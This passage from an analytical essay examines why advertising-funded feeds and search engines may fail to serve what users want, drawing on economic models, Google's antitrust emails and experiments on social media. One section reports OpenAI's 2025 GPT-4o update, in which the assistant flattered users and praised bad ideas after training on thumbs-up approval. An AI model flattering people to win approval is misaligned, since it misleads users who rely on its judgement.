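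Suppose someone wants politics on half her visits and gardening on the other half, and the system cannot predict which. Whatever it shows her, it will be right half the time. If a month of angry political clips left her wanting politics on nine visits out of ten, the system could be right 90% of the time by always showing politics. It would have an incentive to change her preferences this way only if it counted later clicks when choosing earlier clips. A system that picks each post only for its chance of an immediate click has no such incentive, although it might still change her preferences by accident.

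The dispute is mostly about whether today's systems do this. Changing someone's tastes is hard, and the gain in predictability could easily be lost among everything else that affects what she clicks. The gain may also be small compared with what a system gets from matching the tastes she already has. And a change in what people click doesn't always mean that their tastes have changed. A video site that introduces someone to a gardening channel makes her next clicks more predictable, but she may have liked gardening all along.

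Facebook has experimented with using reinforcement learning to decide which notifications to send. This method can learn to accept a loss now for a larger reward later, which suggests that the company wanted a system that plans at least a little way ahead. The experiment does not show that the system changed anyone's tastes, or even that it could have. Harris nevertheless makes much the same claim as Russell, that the machines profit by making people more and more predictable. Wiblin, who had watched the documentary in which Harris made his case, was sympathetic to its conclusions but not fully convinced by its arguments.

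Russell's claim seems plausible as a warning about future systems but unproven for present ones. It is also a poor argument against advertising in particular, because a subscription service that maximised clicks would have the same reason to make its users predictable. The rest of the case against advertising does not depend on his claim.

### Harris's case for subscriptions

Harris wants platforms to charge their users. If people paid Facebook a yearly fee instead of seeing advertisements, the company would have reason to satisfy them as much as possible, even if they used it for five minutes a day instead of fifty. He thinks engineers would also find it more inspiring to improve people's lives than to get them to click on advertisements.

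Wiblin found the present arrangement strange because, by his estimate, Facebook earned only tens of cents for each hour an American spent on it. He thought that even someone on the minimum wage might pay 10 or 20 cents an hour for a service designed to serve their interests. But he doubted that such a service would work as a business. The people most willing to pay are often the richest, who are also worth the most to advertisers, so the company would have to charge them more, and people hate paying different prices for the same thing. He also did not expect Facebook to redesign the whole service if only 10% of users subscribed. It might just remove the advertisements for subscribers and leave them with a feed designed to hold the attention of users who still see them.

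Harris suggested tiered pricing for the first problem. For the second, he raised the possibility of Congress requiring every large platform to switch to subscriptions, with a subsidised basic version for people who could not pay.

The models give him some support. When Ichihashi and Kim let platforms charge a price instead of selling attention, every platform chooses zero addictiveness. But they assume that a platform's income then doesn't depend on how much people use it, which may not hold for real subscription services. Suppose 5% of light viewers and 2% of heavy viewers cancel a $10-a-month video service each month. Light viewers stay for 20 months on average and pay $200, while heavy viewers stay for 50 months and pay $500. If watching more is what makes people stay, the company gains $300 by turning a light viewer into a heavy one. It has less reason than an advertising company to keep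 someone watching longer if she already watches a lot and would never cancel, since her extra hours earn it nothing.

Users also have to pay the fee, which can be more than the improvement is worth to them. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, the subscription fee equals everything the user gains from the platform, so she is no better off than without it. Ichihashi and Kim find a case in which she would prefer the worse service. In their example, the user has half an hour to divide between two platforms and no other use for the time. By their formula, her net benefit is 0.36 from the free, slightly addictive versions and 0.34 from the better versions after she pays for both.

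## Why an established company finds it hard to replace its own revenue

Google and Meta lose some of their present income when a user moves to a service with fewer advertisements, whereas a start-up choosing between subscriptions and advertising has no income to lose. Economists have studied this problem since the 1960s, mostly with factories and patents in mind. They disagree about whether an established company, or incumbent, has more or less reason than a newcomer to build a better product.

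### Arrow's replacement effect

The economist Kenneth Arrow made the case for less. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, compared a monopolist that finds a cheaper way to make its product with an inventor who licenses the same idea to a competitive industry. The inventor had no profit from the industry before, so everything the invention earns is a gain. The monopolist was already making a profit, and gains only the increase:

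incumbent's gain = profit with the new product − profit it makes already

For example, an incumbent might earn 100 from its service, while a better service would earn 120 in its place and cost 50 to build. The incumbent would gain only 20, less than the development cost, so it has no financial reason to build the better service. A newcomer that could take over the whole market would gain 120, or 70 after paying for development, so it builds. Economists call this the replacement effect, because most of the incumbent's new profit would replace profit it already earns. Arrow wrote that existing monopoly power "acts as a strong disincentive to further innovation".

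The old profit matters less when the new product is much better. If an incumbent earning 100 could earn 300 from a new service, it would gain 200, so it builds the service too. Arrow proved that a competitive inventor always has a stronger incentive than a monopolist, but that the ratio between their incentives shrinks as the invention gets bigger. This partly supports Christiano's expectation that companies will build a service once it is valuable enough, but the value has to reach the company as profit. Arrow's monopolist won't replace a product that earns 100 with a loyal assistant that would earn 95, however much its users would like the assistant.

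The example assumes that the new service replaces the old one completely. If the old service kept enough users to bring in 40, the incumbent would earn 160 from both and would build the new one. *Product Innovation Incentives* finds that Arrow's ranking can reverse when the invention is a new product rather than a cheaper way of making the old one. In its model, a monopolist selling both products has more incentive to innovate than a newcomer competing against the old product, provided the new product is of higher quality. The newcomer has to compete on price with the old product's seller, while the monopolist can set both prices.

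### When a rival might build it first

Arrow also assumed that nobody but the monopolist could invent. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery dropped this assumption in 1982 and reached the opposite conclusion. Suppose that if a newcomer builds the new service, the incumbent's profit falls from 100 to 30 and the newcomer earns 70. If the incumbent builds first, it keeps the market to itself and earns 120. Building first is now worth 90 to the incumbent, since the alternative is 30 and not 100, while entering is worth only 70 to the newcomer. In a race for a patent, the incumbent will therefore outspend the newcomer. More generally, it will do so whenever:

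one company's profit with the new product > the two companies' combined profits if they compete

Here 120 is more than 30 plus 70. The condition usually holds because competitors cut prices, which passes some of the profit to customers. In the summary of this result in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, the industry then tends to remain a monopoly under the same company.

But users do not necessarily get the new service. Suppose it serves them so well that it carries few advertisements and would earn the incumbent only 90, while the old service earns 100. If a newcomer launched it, the incumbent would keep 30 and the newcomer would earn 60. The incumbent would therefore pay up to 70 for a patent that kept the newcomer out. It would then leave the invention unused, because the old service earns more.

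Which result applies depends mostly on whether a rival can build the service and whether building first would keep the rival out. With a development cost of 50, the incumbent's choice looks like this:

| Situation | Profit if it builds | Profit if it doesn't | Gain | Does it build? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else can build the service | 120 | 100 | 20 | No |
| A rival will build it unless the incumbent does so first | 120 | 30 | 90 | Yes |
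| A rival has already built it | 85 | 30 | 55 | Yes |

The pre-emption result in the middle row depends on further assumptions. Gilbert and Newbery assumed that a company which spends enough is certain to succeed. If success is uncertain, the incumbent keeps earning 100 until someone succeeds, so it has less reason to hurry. According to Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, they also assumed that the winner of a patent cannot sell it. If companies can sell patents, the one that develops the technology most efficiently wins the race. A newcomer able to build the service for 40 would do so and then sell it to the incumbent for between 70 and 90.

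A head start can also matter. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* explains that in some models of patent races, an arbitrarily small lead lets the leader shut out its rival while spending no more than a monopolist would. In other models, past research does not improve a company's chances of making the discovery, so no company can pull ahead and all of them keep competing.

The last row of the table is the most realistic for AI assistants. No single patent covers them, and Google could not have kept OpenAI out by launching one first. Once a rival has a good assistant, the incumbent's old revenue is at risk whatever it does, so it has less to lose by building its own. But it only has to match what the rival offers, so if the rival's assistant carries advertisements, competition gives the incumbent little reason to offer one without them.

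### Advertisers as the best customers

These models treat a company as one person comparing profits. Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, focused instead on how managers choose projects. One of his cases in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997) was Seagate, a leading maker of disk drives for desktop computers. By 1985 its engineers had built prototypes of a smaller drive, but the computer makers who bought most of its products wanted more storage than the smaller drive offered, so Seagate's managers shelved it. Newer companies sold small drives for portable computers, improved them, and then won desktop customers too. Seagate's managers had listened to their best customers and invested where the returns looked highest, as good managers usually do.

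The best customers of a platform funded by advertising are its advertisers. They have no reason to ask for a feed that the nurse closes after ten minutes, or a search engine that answers her question before she sees an advertisement. On Christensen's account, managers could reject such projects without any ill will towards users, because no paying customer is asking for them.

The comparison with Seagate is inexact because a platform has nothing to sell without its users. The technology analyst Ben Thompson argues in Stratechery's *Aggregator's AI Risk* (2024) that companies such as Google win by giving users the best experience, and that suppliers then have to go where the users are. Advertisers are in much the same position as suppliers, so a company with enough users can risk disappointing advertisers.

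Google seems to have done that. In August 2024, the court in *United States v. Google* ruled against the company, which the Justice Department and a group of states had accused of illegally protecting its monopoly in search. The court dealt with remedies a year later in a *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). It found that Google had charged advertisers more for text advertisements than a competitive market would allow, and had earned monopoly profits by doing so. The Department of Justice's *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC* also quotes the court's finding that the product had got worse for advertisers, because Google told them less about the searches that triggered their advertisements and no longer let them opt out of keyword matching, in which Google decides which other searches are close enough to the words they chose. According to AdExchanger's *Noteworthy nuggets from the 286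 page search antitrust ruling against Google*, the judge thought the only apparent limits on Google's prices were outcry from advertisers and bad publicity. Google's advertising revenue rose from nearly $47 billion in 2014 to more than $146 billion in 2021.

Google would not have treated advertisers this way if it did whatever its best customers wanted. Christensen's argument therefore fits Google only if it is about advertisers' money rather than their wishes. The ruling fits Arrow's argument better, because it describes the monopoly profits that an incumbent stands to lose. The finding on quality concerns what Google sold to advertisers, so it is not evidence that search results got worse for users.

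### Targets inside the company

Even if a better service would eventually pay off, the people who build it have to meet targets before then. Google's emails from 2019, which the government used as evidence at the trial, show this in unusual detail.

In early February 2019, Google's finance staff wanted the search team to aim for a few million more daily desktop users in the United States and Germany. Three search executives discussed how to respond in *Getting ridiculous* (Gomes, Fox and Thakur, 2019). Shashi Thakur said he couldn't adjust the number of users that precisely, and that Google's founders had separated search from advertising for a good reason. Nick Fox explained the advertising team's complaint by comparing Google to a factory where the advertising team was responsible for the price of each product and the search team for the quantity sold. The advertising team thought it was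 doing all it could on price while the search team was doing too little on quantity.

Thakur compared search to a shopping mall. Each shop is a task the user wants to complete, each product she looks at is a query, and each purchase is a click on an advertisement. His team wanted users to return often but finish each task quickly, which might mean fewer queries and ad clicks per visit. He thought this was worthwhile in the long term, though he expected the analogy to disappoint the finance and advertising staff.

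The delay matters because companies judge most changes by short experiments. Suppose the nurse looks something up ten times a month and needs four queries each time. An improvement cuts this to three, and her monthly queries fall at once from 40 to 30. If she likes the improvement enough to look things up 2% more often each month, her queries take 15 months to return to 40, so a three-month experiment would show only a loss.

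Targets were easier for the advertising team. Fox said it promised a set of changes, measured how much each one added to revenue per search, and added up the results. He thought this approach had produced strong revenue growth, but also two and a half screens of advertisements on some mobile searches. He preferred the search team's approach. He also pointed out that search was the company's main source of revenue and that revenue was weak, so requests like these would probably continue.

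Concern about investors also affected which targets Google published. A draft of its 2019 objectives included a 2% increase in commercial queries, the kind people make when they want to buy something. Google removed the query growth figures from the published objectives because an employee feared that a leak would raise investors' expectations. Fox reported that Jerry Dischler, an advertising executive, was unhappy with the change.

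### The code yellow

Later that day Dischler declared an emergency in *Search revenue code yellow* (2019), an email that Darin Fisher of the Chrome browser team forwarded to Gomes. Dischler reported steady weakness in daily revenue and blamed slow growth in queries, late launches of changes that raise revenue, and lower spending by some advertisers. A core team would meet three times a week until revenue had matched the forecast for at least a week and the launches were on track. Facebook's automatic alarm on advertising revenue served a similar purpose. In these emails, nobody at Google proposed a comparable emergency over whether searchers were finding what they needed.

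Benedict Gomes, who ran Search, wrote the next day that his team was "getting too close to the money". He was happy to help find out why queries were falling short, but not to help make up lost revenue. He worried that they were thinking only about growth, but added that he could be persuaded either way.

By the end of April the argument was about Chrome. Seven months earlier, the Chrome team had changed the browser's address bar in a way that led people to search less. Every team involved, including advertising, had approved the change, and searches fell by as much as they had expected. With revenue below plan, the executives considered undoing the change. Anil Sabharwal of Chrome wrote that they all agreed undoing it would be worse for users. He offered other changes that would increase searches, such as new suggestions in the address bar. Fox agreed that the new version was better for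 users, but he doubted that it mattered much to them and thought a lot of revenue was at stake.

Dischler (2019) tried again on 3 May in *Important SQV Update*. He warned that the sales team was about to miss its quota for a second quarter running, that Google would fall short of the stock market's expectations, and that a lower share price would hurt morale among staff trying to live in expensive cities. He asked, "how badly do we want to hit our numbers this quarter?" He suggested reconsidering the reversal or finding quick changes that would increase queries, such as making the search box more prominent on new tabs. He said he was proud of Google's "pure approach" and that he had not pushed harder because he did not want to damage any team's culture.

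The exchange ended with the reversal undecided, so it does not show that Google made Chrome worse to meet its target. It also comes from a bad quarter, and government lawyers chose it to help their case. Google argued in its defence that it had won about 90% of the search market by offering a better product (*Google's 2019 'Code Yellow' blurred line between search, ads*, The Star, 2023).

A remark by Sabharwal, who was defending the user's side, is more telling than Dischler's pressure. He wrote that, in hindsight, the teams would probably not have launched the address bar changes until they could balance them with others that increased searches. He wanted the changes together to produce a gain. Under such a rule, a team can make an improvement that loses revenue, but must wait for another change to offset the loss. Small improvements can launch this way, but a feed or search engine rebuilt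 entirely around users' preferences might lose more revenue than any collection of small changes could make up.

### Google's move to AI answers

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google faced a rival that could answer many of the questions people typed into Google. Google had good reasons to respond slowly. Thompson pointed out that a chatbot gives one answer where a search engine offers many results, which makes it much harder to please everyone, and that AI raised the cost of both computing and data. A single answer may also give people less reason to click on advertisements. If, for example, a page of results cost 0.2 cents to produce and earned 3 cents, while an AI answer cost 1 cent and earned 2.5, Google's profit on each search would fall from 2.8 cents to 1.5. It would then need almost twice as many searches to earn the same profit.

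Google also had a reputation to protect. In February 2024 it stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people after users posted historically inaccurate images, such as female popes. A start-up could more easily have survived the same embarrassment. Some of Google's caution may have come from fear of making mistakes rather than of losing advertising revenue.

Google added AI answers to its search engine despite the risk to its advertising revenue. In May 2024 it began showing users in the United States AI Overviews, which are written summaries at the top of many results pages. A year later it gave them AI Mode, which answers searches and takes follow-up questions. Its parent company, Alphabet, reported search revenue of about $175 billion for 2023, $198 billion for 2024 and $225 billion for 2025, growing about 13% each year.

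So the replacement effect did not stop Google from launching AI answers, and its search revenue kept growing afterward. The timing fits the last row of the table, since Google launched them after a rival had a product that threatened its existing revenue. The AI answers may not have caused the growth, since Google might have earned as much or more without them, but the growth makes it hard to argue that they were bound to ruin the business.

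Google also avoided having to replace most of its revenue by putting the summaries on the page that already carried its advertisements, and later selling advertisements within them. The move is therefore weak evidence of whether Google would put users ahead of advertisers. A harder test would be whether it would offer an answer that users preferred but that permanently lowered its revenue.

### Netflix and its discs

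Netflix did replace its main source of income. It began by mailing DVDs to subscribers, and in 2007 it added online streaming at no extra charge. In 2011 it started charging for the two services separately, which raised the monthly price of both from about $10 to $16. It lost 800,000 American subscribers in one quarter, and its share price fell by more than half within months. Netflix continued with streaming, which became nearly all of its business, and mailed its last disc in September 2023.

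Part of the explanation is that any company with the rights to films could stream them, so Netflix could not have protected its disc business by waiting. But Netflix also had an advantage that Google and Meta lack, because the people who paid for discs were the same people who wanted streaming, and a subscriber who switched kept paying Netflix. If the nurse switches to a feed that shows her ten minutes of family clips and then stops, advertisers will pay less to reach her there, and the company will have to persuade her to pay the difference or accept the lost revenue.

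## The case that the obstacle is knowing what users want

A company willing to accept the lost revenue would still have to work out which feed the nurse wants. Vendrov and Nixon thought in 2019 that this was the harder problem. They asked why recommender systems did not already give people what they would want on reflection, when so many people would benefit. They reasoned that, since companies rarely pass up easy profits, at least one of three explanations had to hold. Systems that did this might not be worth much money, they might be very hard to build, or the knowledge behind them might be a public good, which any company could use once another had paid for the research.

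Vendrov and Nixon concluded that the obstacle was partly the difficulty of the problem and partly that solving it is a public good. They compared the problem to image recognition before AlexNet, the 2012 program that made neural networks popular for the task. Google neither invented nor funded AlexNet, but invested heavily after seeing it work. Vendrov and Nixon expected companies and investors to do the same once someone showed that a feed built on users' considered preferences was practical and profitable. Their median guess was that 10 to 30 researchers, working for three to five years, could bring that demonstration forward by three years. They also estimated a chance of about 30% that they were wrong in a way that would badly undermine their analysis.

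The public-good explanation is partly about incentives too. If a reliable way to measure satisfaction cost $500 million to develop and was worth $300 million to each of three companies, none would pay for it alone, even though it would be worth $900 million to them together. But the remedy would be fairly cheap, because universities or charities could do the research without changing how the companies earn money.

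A reader suggested in the comments that advertising might be the bottleneck. Vendrov replied that research was the bigger constraint. He believed that if companies had "a robust and well-validated metric" of how well they served users, most would start optimising for it, even if that somewhat reduced short-term growth or revenue. His model for such a metric was differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much published data can reveal about any one person, which gives engineers a number they can calculate and defend.

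Vendrov cited as evidence Twitter's request for research on how to measure the "health" of its conversations, and Facebook's decision to show less news. Neither is strong evidence. Twitter's request shows that it lacked a measure, but not how much revenue it would have given up for healthier conversations. Facebook changed its feed without the kind of metric he described, which suggests that companies can sometimes act on a rough judgement.

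### Services without advertisers

Many services without advertisers also rely on engagement to rank content, which suggests that advertising is not the whole explanation. Stray gives the BBC as an example, and Vendrov and Nixon list Netflix among the services that optimise for things that are easy to count. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its customers' star ratings 10% more accurately than its own software. One commenter on Vendrov and Nixon's post remembered that ratings had been very good for finding films, and regretted that Netflix had since moved to other measures.

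An engineer who worked on Netflix's recommendations replied that it was unclear what serving users better would mean. People certainly prefer Netflix's suggestions to films picked at random, but the engineer knew of no way to measure progress beyond that. Few customers rate anything, and many say they want uplifting documentaries but then watch reality shows about crime. If Netflix gave them the documentaries and more of them cancelled, it would be hard to tell whether the recommendations had failed or those people were better off without Netflix.

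A version of Harris's case for subscriptions also came up in the discussion. It has the same weakness, because Netflix gains from heavier viewing if that keeps people from cancelling. The BBC has less reason to want heavy viewing, though it too needs an audience to justify its public funding. A service can therefore end up ranking by engagement even without advertisers. These cases don't show whether Meta would stop ranking by engagement if it had a better measure.

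### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that a platform could make its users worse off while trying only to make them happy. They compare the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips. The host might refill the bowl even though the guest hopes someone will take it away. If she had finished a bowl of salad instead, refilling it would probably have been right.

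In the model, each user has two selves, one impulsive and one reflective. If a post appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next post without thinking. Only when a post doesn't appeal to the impulsive self can the reflective self decide whether to stop. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and it correctly foresees how long the impulsive self will keep her there. The company sees how many posts she looks at, but not what they are worth to her.

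Four numbers determine what happens. A post is worth *v* to the reflective self while she is still interested, and the time it takes would be worth *W* elsewhere. After each post there is a chance *q* that she is still interested in seeing more. And there is a chance *p*, which Kleinberg and his co-authors call moreishness, that a post draws her straight on to the next one. On average:

posts per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

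value of a visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first part covers the posts she wants to see and the second covers those she scrolls through after she would rather have stopped. For example, let each post be worth 2 cents to the nurse while she is interested, let her time be worth 1 cent per post elsewhere, and let *q* be 0.8. She then wants to see five posts on a typical visit and gains a cent from each. The company can lengthen her visits in two ways:

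| Feed | Chance she is still interested (q) | Moreishness (p) | Posts per visit | Value of a visit to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 5 cents |
| Holds her interest longer | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 9 cents |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 1 cent |
| More moreish still | 0.80 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| Too moreish | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0 | She stays away |

Two of these feeds raise her average visit from five posts to nine. One nearly doubles the value she gets from a visit and the other destroys most of it, but the company records the same number of posts per visit for both. In the model, if the company keeps making the feed more moreish, her visits lengthen until they are worth nothing to her, and then she abruptly quits. The company's engagement figures can improve at every step until she does.

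Posts that are hard to resist can also be enjoyable, so removing everything that appeals to impulse would not solve the problem. If each post is worth 2 cents plus 0.8 times its moreishness, raising *p* from 0 to 0.5 lengthens the visit to six posts and makes it worth 6 cents instead of 5. At *p* = 0.8, the visit is nine posts long but worth only 4.2 cents. The longest visit she will put up with, about 13.6 posts, is again worth nothing. Past some point, longer visits therefore change from a good sign to a bad one, and the company cannot identify that point from session length alone.

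Ichihashi and Kim's addictive platform also left its user with nothing, but it did so to earn money. Kleinberg and colleagues get the same result without a profit motive, so better incentives alone would not solve the problem. A browser extension that reordered the nurse's feed would make the same mistake if it could learn only from her clicks and viewing time.

The result depends on how little the company knows. A real company can see who comes back and ask people what they thought of a visit, and Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that even small amounts of such data could help it tell the feeds apart. But a company that earns a fixed amount from each post viewed makes the same money from both nine-post feeds, so it has little financial reason to investigate which one the nurse has unless it fears she will leave.

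### Creators who learn the formula

Creators also respond to what the platform measures. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who compete for a place in the feed by improving their work, using tricks such as sensational headlines, or both. Quality and tricks each raise engagement, but tricks take less effort and users dislike them. The platform recommends the post that would get the most engagement, leaving out any that the user would rather skip.

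Immorlica and colleagues show that ranking by engagement can leave users worse off than random recommendation, even though it encourages creators to improve their work. For example, a plain post might be worth 10 points to a reader. A creator adds sensationalism, which lowers that value by 15 points, and better reporting, which raises it by 5. The post is now worth zero to the reader, who is just willing to look at it, but it has gained 20 points of engagement and outranks the plain post. If the platform instead chose at random from posts that readers did not mind seeing, creators would have no reason to put effort into either quality or sensationalism, and the reader would get the plain post and its 10 points.

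This doesn't mean that real feeds are worse than random ones, because the random feed in the model contains no spam and every creator's basic post is worth seeing. Users also differ in how much they mind tricks, so a post that only just satisfies one reader may be worth a good deal to another. Immorlica and colleagues offer some evidence for their prediction that quality and tricks go together, from a survey of 1,730 Twitter users. They measured tricks by the anger that readers saw in a tweet, and quality by the number of likes. The correlation between the two in the ranked feed was small, at 0.13, and a tweet may get likes for being angry rather than good.

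In the model, an obvious remedy such as making tricks harder to use can lower the average quality of what people see, because creators who use fewer tricks need less quality to make up for them. Ranking by quality can produce more engagement than ranking by engagement once creators have adjusted, so even a company that cared only about engagement might prefer it. But Immorlica and colleagues call ranking by quality idealised, because a platform can't always identify quality from its data.

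### Evidence of a gap

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared what Twitter chose for people with what those people said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users. A browser extension hid each user's Twitter page while it collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown them and the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed. The users then answered questions about each tweet, in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

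The ranked tweets expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much the chronological tweets varied). They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, each by 0.24 standard deviations, and left readers with a slightly worse opinion of those opponents. Users did not prefer the political tweets the ranking selected, although Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the service when tweets were ranked.

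The audit compares tweets from the ranking with tweets from accounts that people had chosen to follow, which separates the ranking's effect from users' own choice of accounts. It doesn't show that users disliked the ranking as a whole. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked tweets to make people happier and less angry, sad or anxious, on the theory that people return to services that make them feel good. Instead, readers reported more of all four emotions, including happiness. The audit can't establish whether Twitter ranked this way to make money or because it mistook engagement for satisfaction.

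Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song studied time spent on apps instead of individual posts. Their experiment, reported in *Digital Addiction* (2022), involved about 2,000 American adults with Android phones. Some participants could set daily limits on their own use of social media and similar apps, but weren't paid to. This group cut their use by 22 minutes a day, or about 16%, over 12 weeks. People content with their habits would have had little reason to set limits that reduced their use.

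Other participants could earn $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use. They used the apps 56 minutes a day less while the payments lasted and 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks afterward, which suggests that part of their earlier use was habit. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song fitted a model to these results and estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use. This estimate depends on the model, but if it is roughly right, a company that treats every minute as wanted is wrong about nearly a third of them and right about the rest, which makes time spent a flawed but informative measure of what users want.

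For news, the gap between what users want and what they get begins with the pages they follow. In *Frictions in News Consumption* (Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman, 2026), more than 3,000 American Facebook users said how partisan and how reliable they wanted their news to be. The news pages they followed were, on average, more partisan and less reliable than they wanted. Most had found these pages through friends' suggestions and prompts on Facebook rather than by searching for them.

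Braghieri and colleagues showed some participants a list of popular news outlets and let them follow or unfollow each one with a single click. Of those who saw the list without any new information, 71% made at least one change. Participants who received only information about the outlets' reliability made no detectable changes. The lists moved people closer to the mix of news they had said they wanted. Four weeks later, these participants reported more trust in the news on Facebook and more satisfaction with it. The researchers also tracked some participants' browsing and found that following a page through the list more than doubled the chance that a person visited that outlet in the next month.

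Vendrov had guessed that 99% of Facebook's users never touch settings for things like political news. The experiment suggests that people will use a control if they are shown it and it is easy to use. It tested which pages people follow, not how Facebook ranks posts, and those pages supply less than half the news in a typical feed. But a list with buttons requires no advance in machine learning. If a tool this simple brings people closer to what they say they want, the difficulty of measuring preferences is a weak reason not to offer it.

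### What can go wrong when companies ask

Christiano's proposal relies on survey answers, and people do not answer consistently. In *I Like It... I Like It Not* (2009), Xavier Amatriain, Josep Pujol and Nuria Oliver had people rate films more than once. A person's ratings of the same film typically differed by 0.56 to 0.82 stars.

Errors of this size make small differences hard to detect. If each answer is off by about 0.6 stars, and one post is truly better than another by 0.2, a company needs about 70 answers on each post to be reasonably sure which is better. The nurse can't give 70 independent answers about the same post, so the company has to pool her answers with those of people whose tastes may differ from hers.

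Collecting more survey answers reduces random error, but it does not correct the bias that arises when some groups respond more often than others. Suppose half of an app's users want light entertainment and half want to learn something, and 1% of the first group and 4% of the second respond to surveys. Four in five answers will then come from people who want to learn. If the company does not correct for this, it may build a feed that bores the half who want entertainment.

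A critic in the comments on Vendrov and Nixon's post raised this possibility, among others. A model trained on a few thousand considered judgements could give high scores to harmful posts unlike anything in its training data. People might also judge badly when asked to reflect, removing all the fun they considered unworthy and then leaving the service because it had become dull. The nurse who ticked "world news" made a milder version of this mistake.

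People can also give accurate answers that make the feed worse for others. Milli and colleagues used their participants' answers to build a third feed from the tweets that each person said they most wanted. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's ranking, but it may have favoured tweets that agreed with the reader's own views. Dai had expected people to complain that such a feed creates a filter bubble. A company could reduce this effect by adding a separate goal, such as showing a range of opinion, but it would then be overruling some of what its users had asked for.

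### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI found that users' approval could mislead an assistant too. On 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made the assistant much more inclined to flatter users and agree with them. People posted examples of it praising plainly bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

On 2 May, OpenAI explained that it had added a new training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. It thought this signal, together with other changes, had weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check. People sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them. Suppose the nurse asks whether to lend her savings to a friend's new restaurant. She may approve of an encouraging answer that evening and wish a year later that the assistant had warned her, but the button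 records only her first reaction.

OpenAI's usual checks did not catch the problem. The update scored well on its standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because the measurements looked good. It later called this the wrong decision.

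The episode is good evidence that measurement is a problem in its own right. ChatGPT carried no advertisements at the time, so OpenAI was not trying to please advertisers, and it had asked users directly instead of inferring their wishes from how long they stayed. OpenAI still benefited commercially when people liked the product and came back, so its incentives were not perfectly aligned with theirs. Its quick reversal also fits Vendrov's claim that companies will act once they know they are serving users badly, although public ridicule made this case unusually easy to recognise and damaging to ignore.

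### Whether companies would use a better measure

Other evidence suggests that knowing what users want is not always enough to make a company provide it. Google's executives knew in 2019 that undoing the Chrome change would be worse for users, and considered it anyway. More research into what users wanted would not have settled that argument. Another commenter on Vendrov and Nixon's post rejected their diagnosis, calling the problem political because the algorithms already did what their makers intended.

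Vendrov's own explanation of why Facebook had no switch for turning off inflammatory political news also involves incentives. He thought so few people would use the switch that no figure Facebook tracked would change, so engineers and product managers had no reason to add it. He also thought users would not trust it, because it might hide an important story or a close friend's post. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, which studies technology policy, reports that companies often tie employees' performance measures to engagement. An engineer at such a company who knew exactly how to improve the nurse's evenings could still hurt their own career prospects by doing so.

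Language models have probably made the technical problem easier since 2019. Vendrov and Nixon hoped for a system that would let people describe, in ordinary words, long-term goals such as getting fit or spending more time with friends. Current assistants can understand such descriptions, but predicting which posts would help is still difficult. If the main obstacle was a lack of research, companies should now be moving towards feeds that serve these goals.

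Vendrov's views have changed somewhat. In October 2021 he accepted that the evidence of specific harms from recommender systems was weak and speculative, but he still thought that optimising for people's considered judgements would be hugely beneficial. In his 2023 essay *The Tyranny of the Marginal User*, he put more weight on incentives, arguing that consumer software gets worse because companies want more daily users, including people who get very little from the product, and so design for whoever is least committed to it.

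For example, a change to an app might attract 10 million new daily users who each value it at $1 a year. The same change might make the app worth $1 a year less to each of its billion existing users, all of whom keep using it. The company would report 1% growth in daily users, but its users as a whole would be $990 million a year worse off. A reliable measure of the app's value to users would show this loss, but a manager with a target for daily users would still have a reason to launch the change.

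## Whether putting users first pays off in the long run

The manager with a target for daily users may also be wrong about what is good for the company. If a billion people slowly tire of an app that has become less useful to them, the company could eventually lose more than it gained from the 10 million newcomers. Mosseri's claim that a better feed is good business depends on this possibility. If he is right, users' interests conflict with revenue mainly because companies judge changes too soon. Several companies have run experiments long enough to check, most of which varied the number of advertisements.

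### Why a two-week test can mislead

Companies usually judge a change with an A/B test, showing the new version to a random group of users for a few days or weeks and comparing them with everyone else. Extra advertisements bring in money on the first day, but users take much longer to notice that the service has got worse and stop using it.

Suppose an app shows 20% more advertisements, and an extra 0.5% of its users leave each week as a result. After two weeks, 1% have left and weekly income is up by about 19%. The gain disappears after just over eight months. By the end of the year, the app has lost 23% of its users and earns over 7% less each week than it did at the start. Its income for the whole year is still about 5% higher, so the change would look like a success even in the annual accounts.

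A two-week test also can't show whether the people who stay will learn to ignore the advertisements. To measure such effects, a company needs a holdout experiment, which keeps a random group of users on a different version for months or years. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by academics and former industry staff, points out that companies reward product teams for short-term gains, so the teams have little reason to wait that long.

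### What Google's users learned about advertisements

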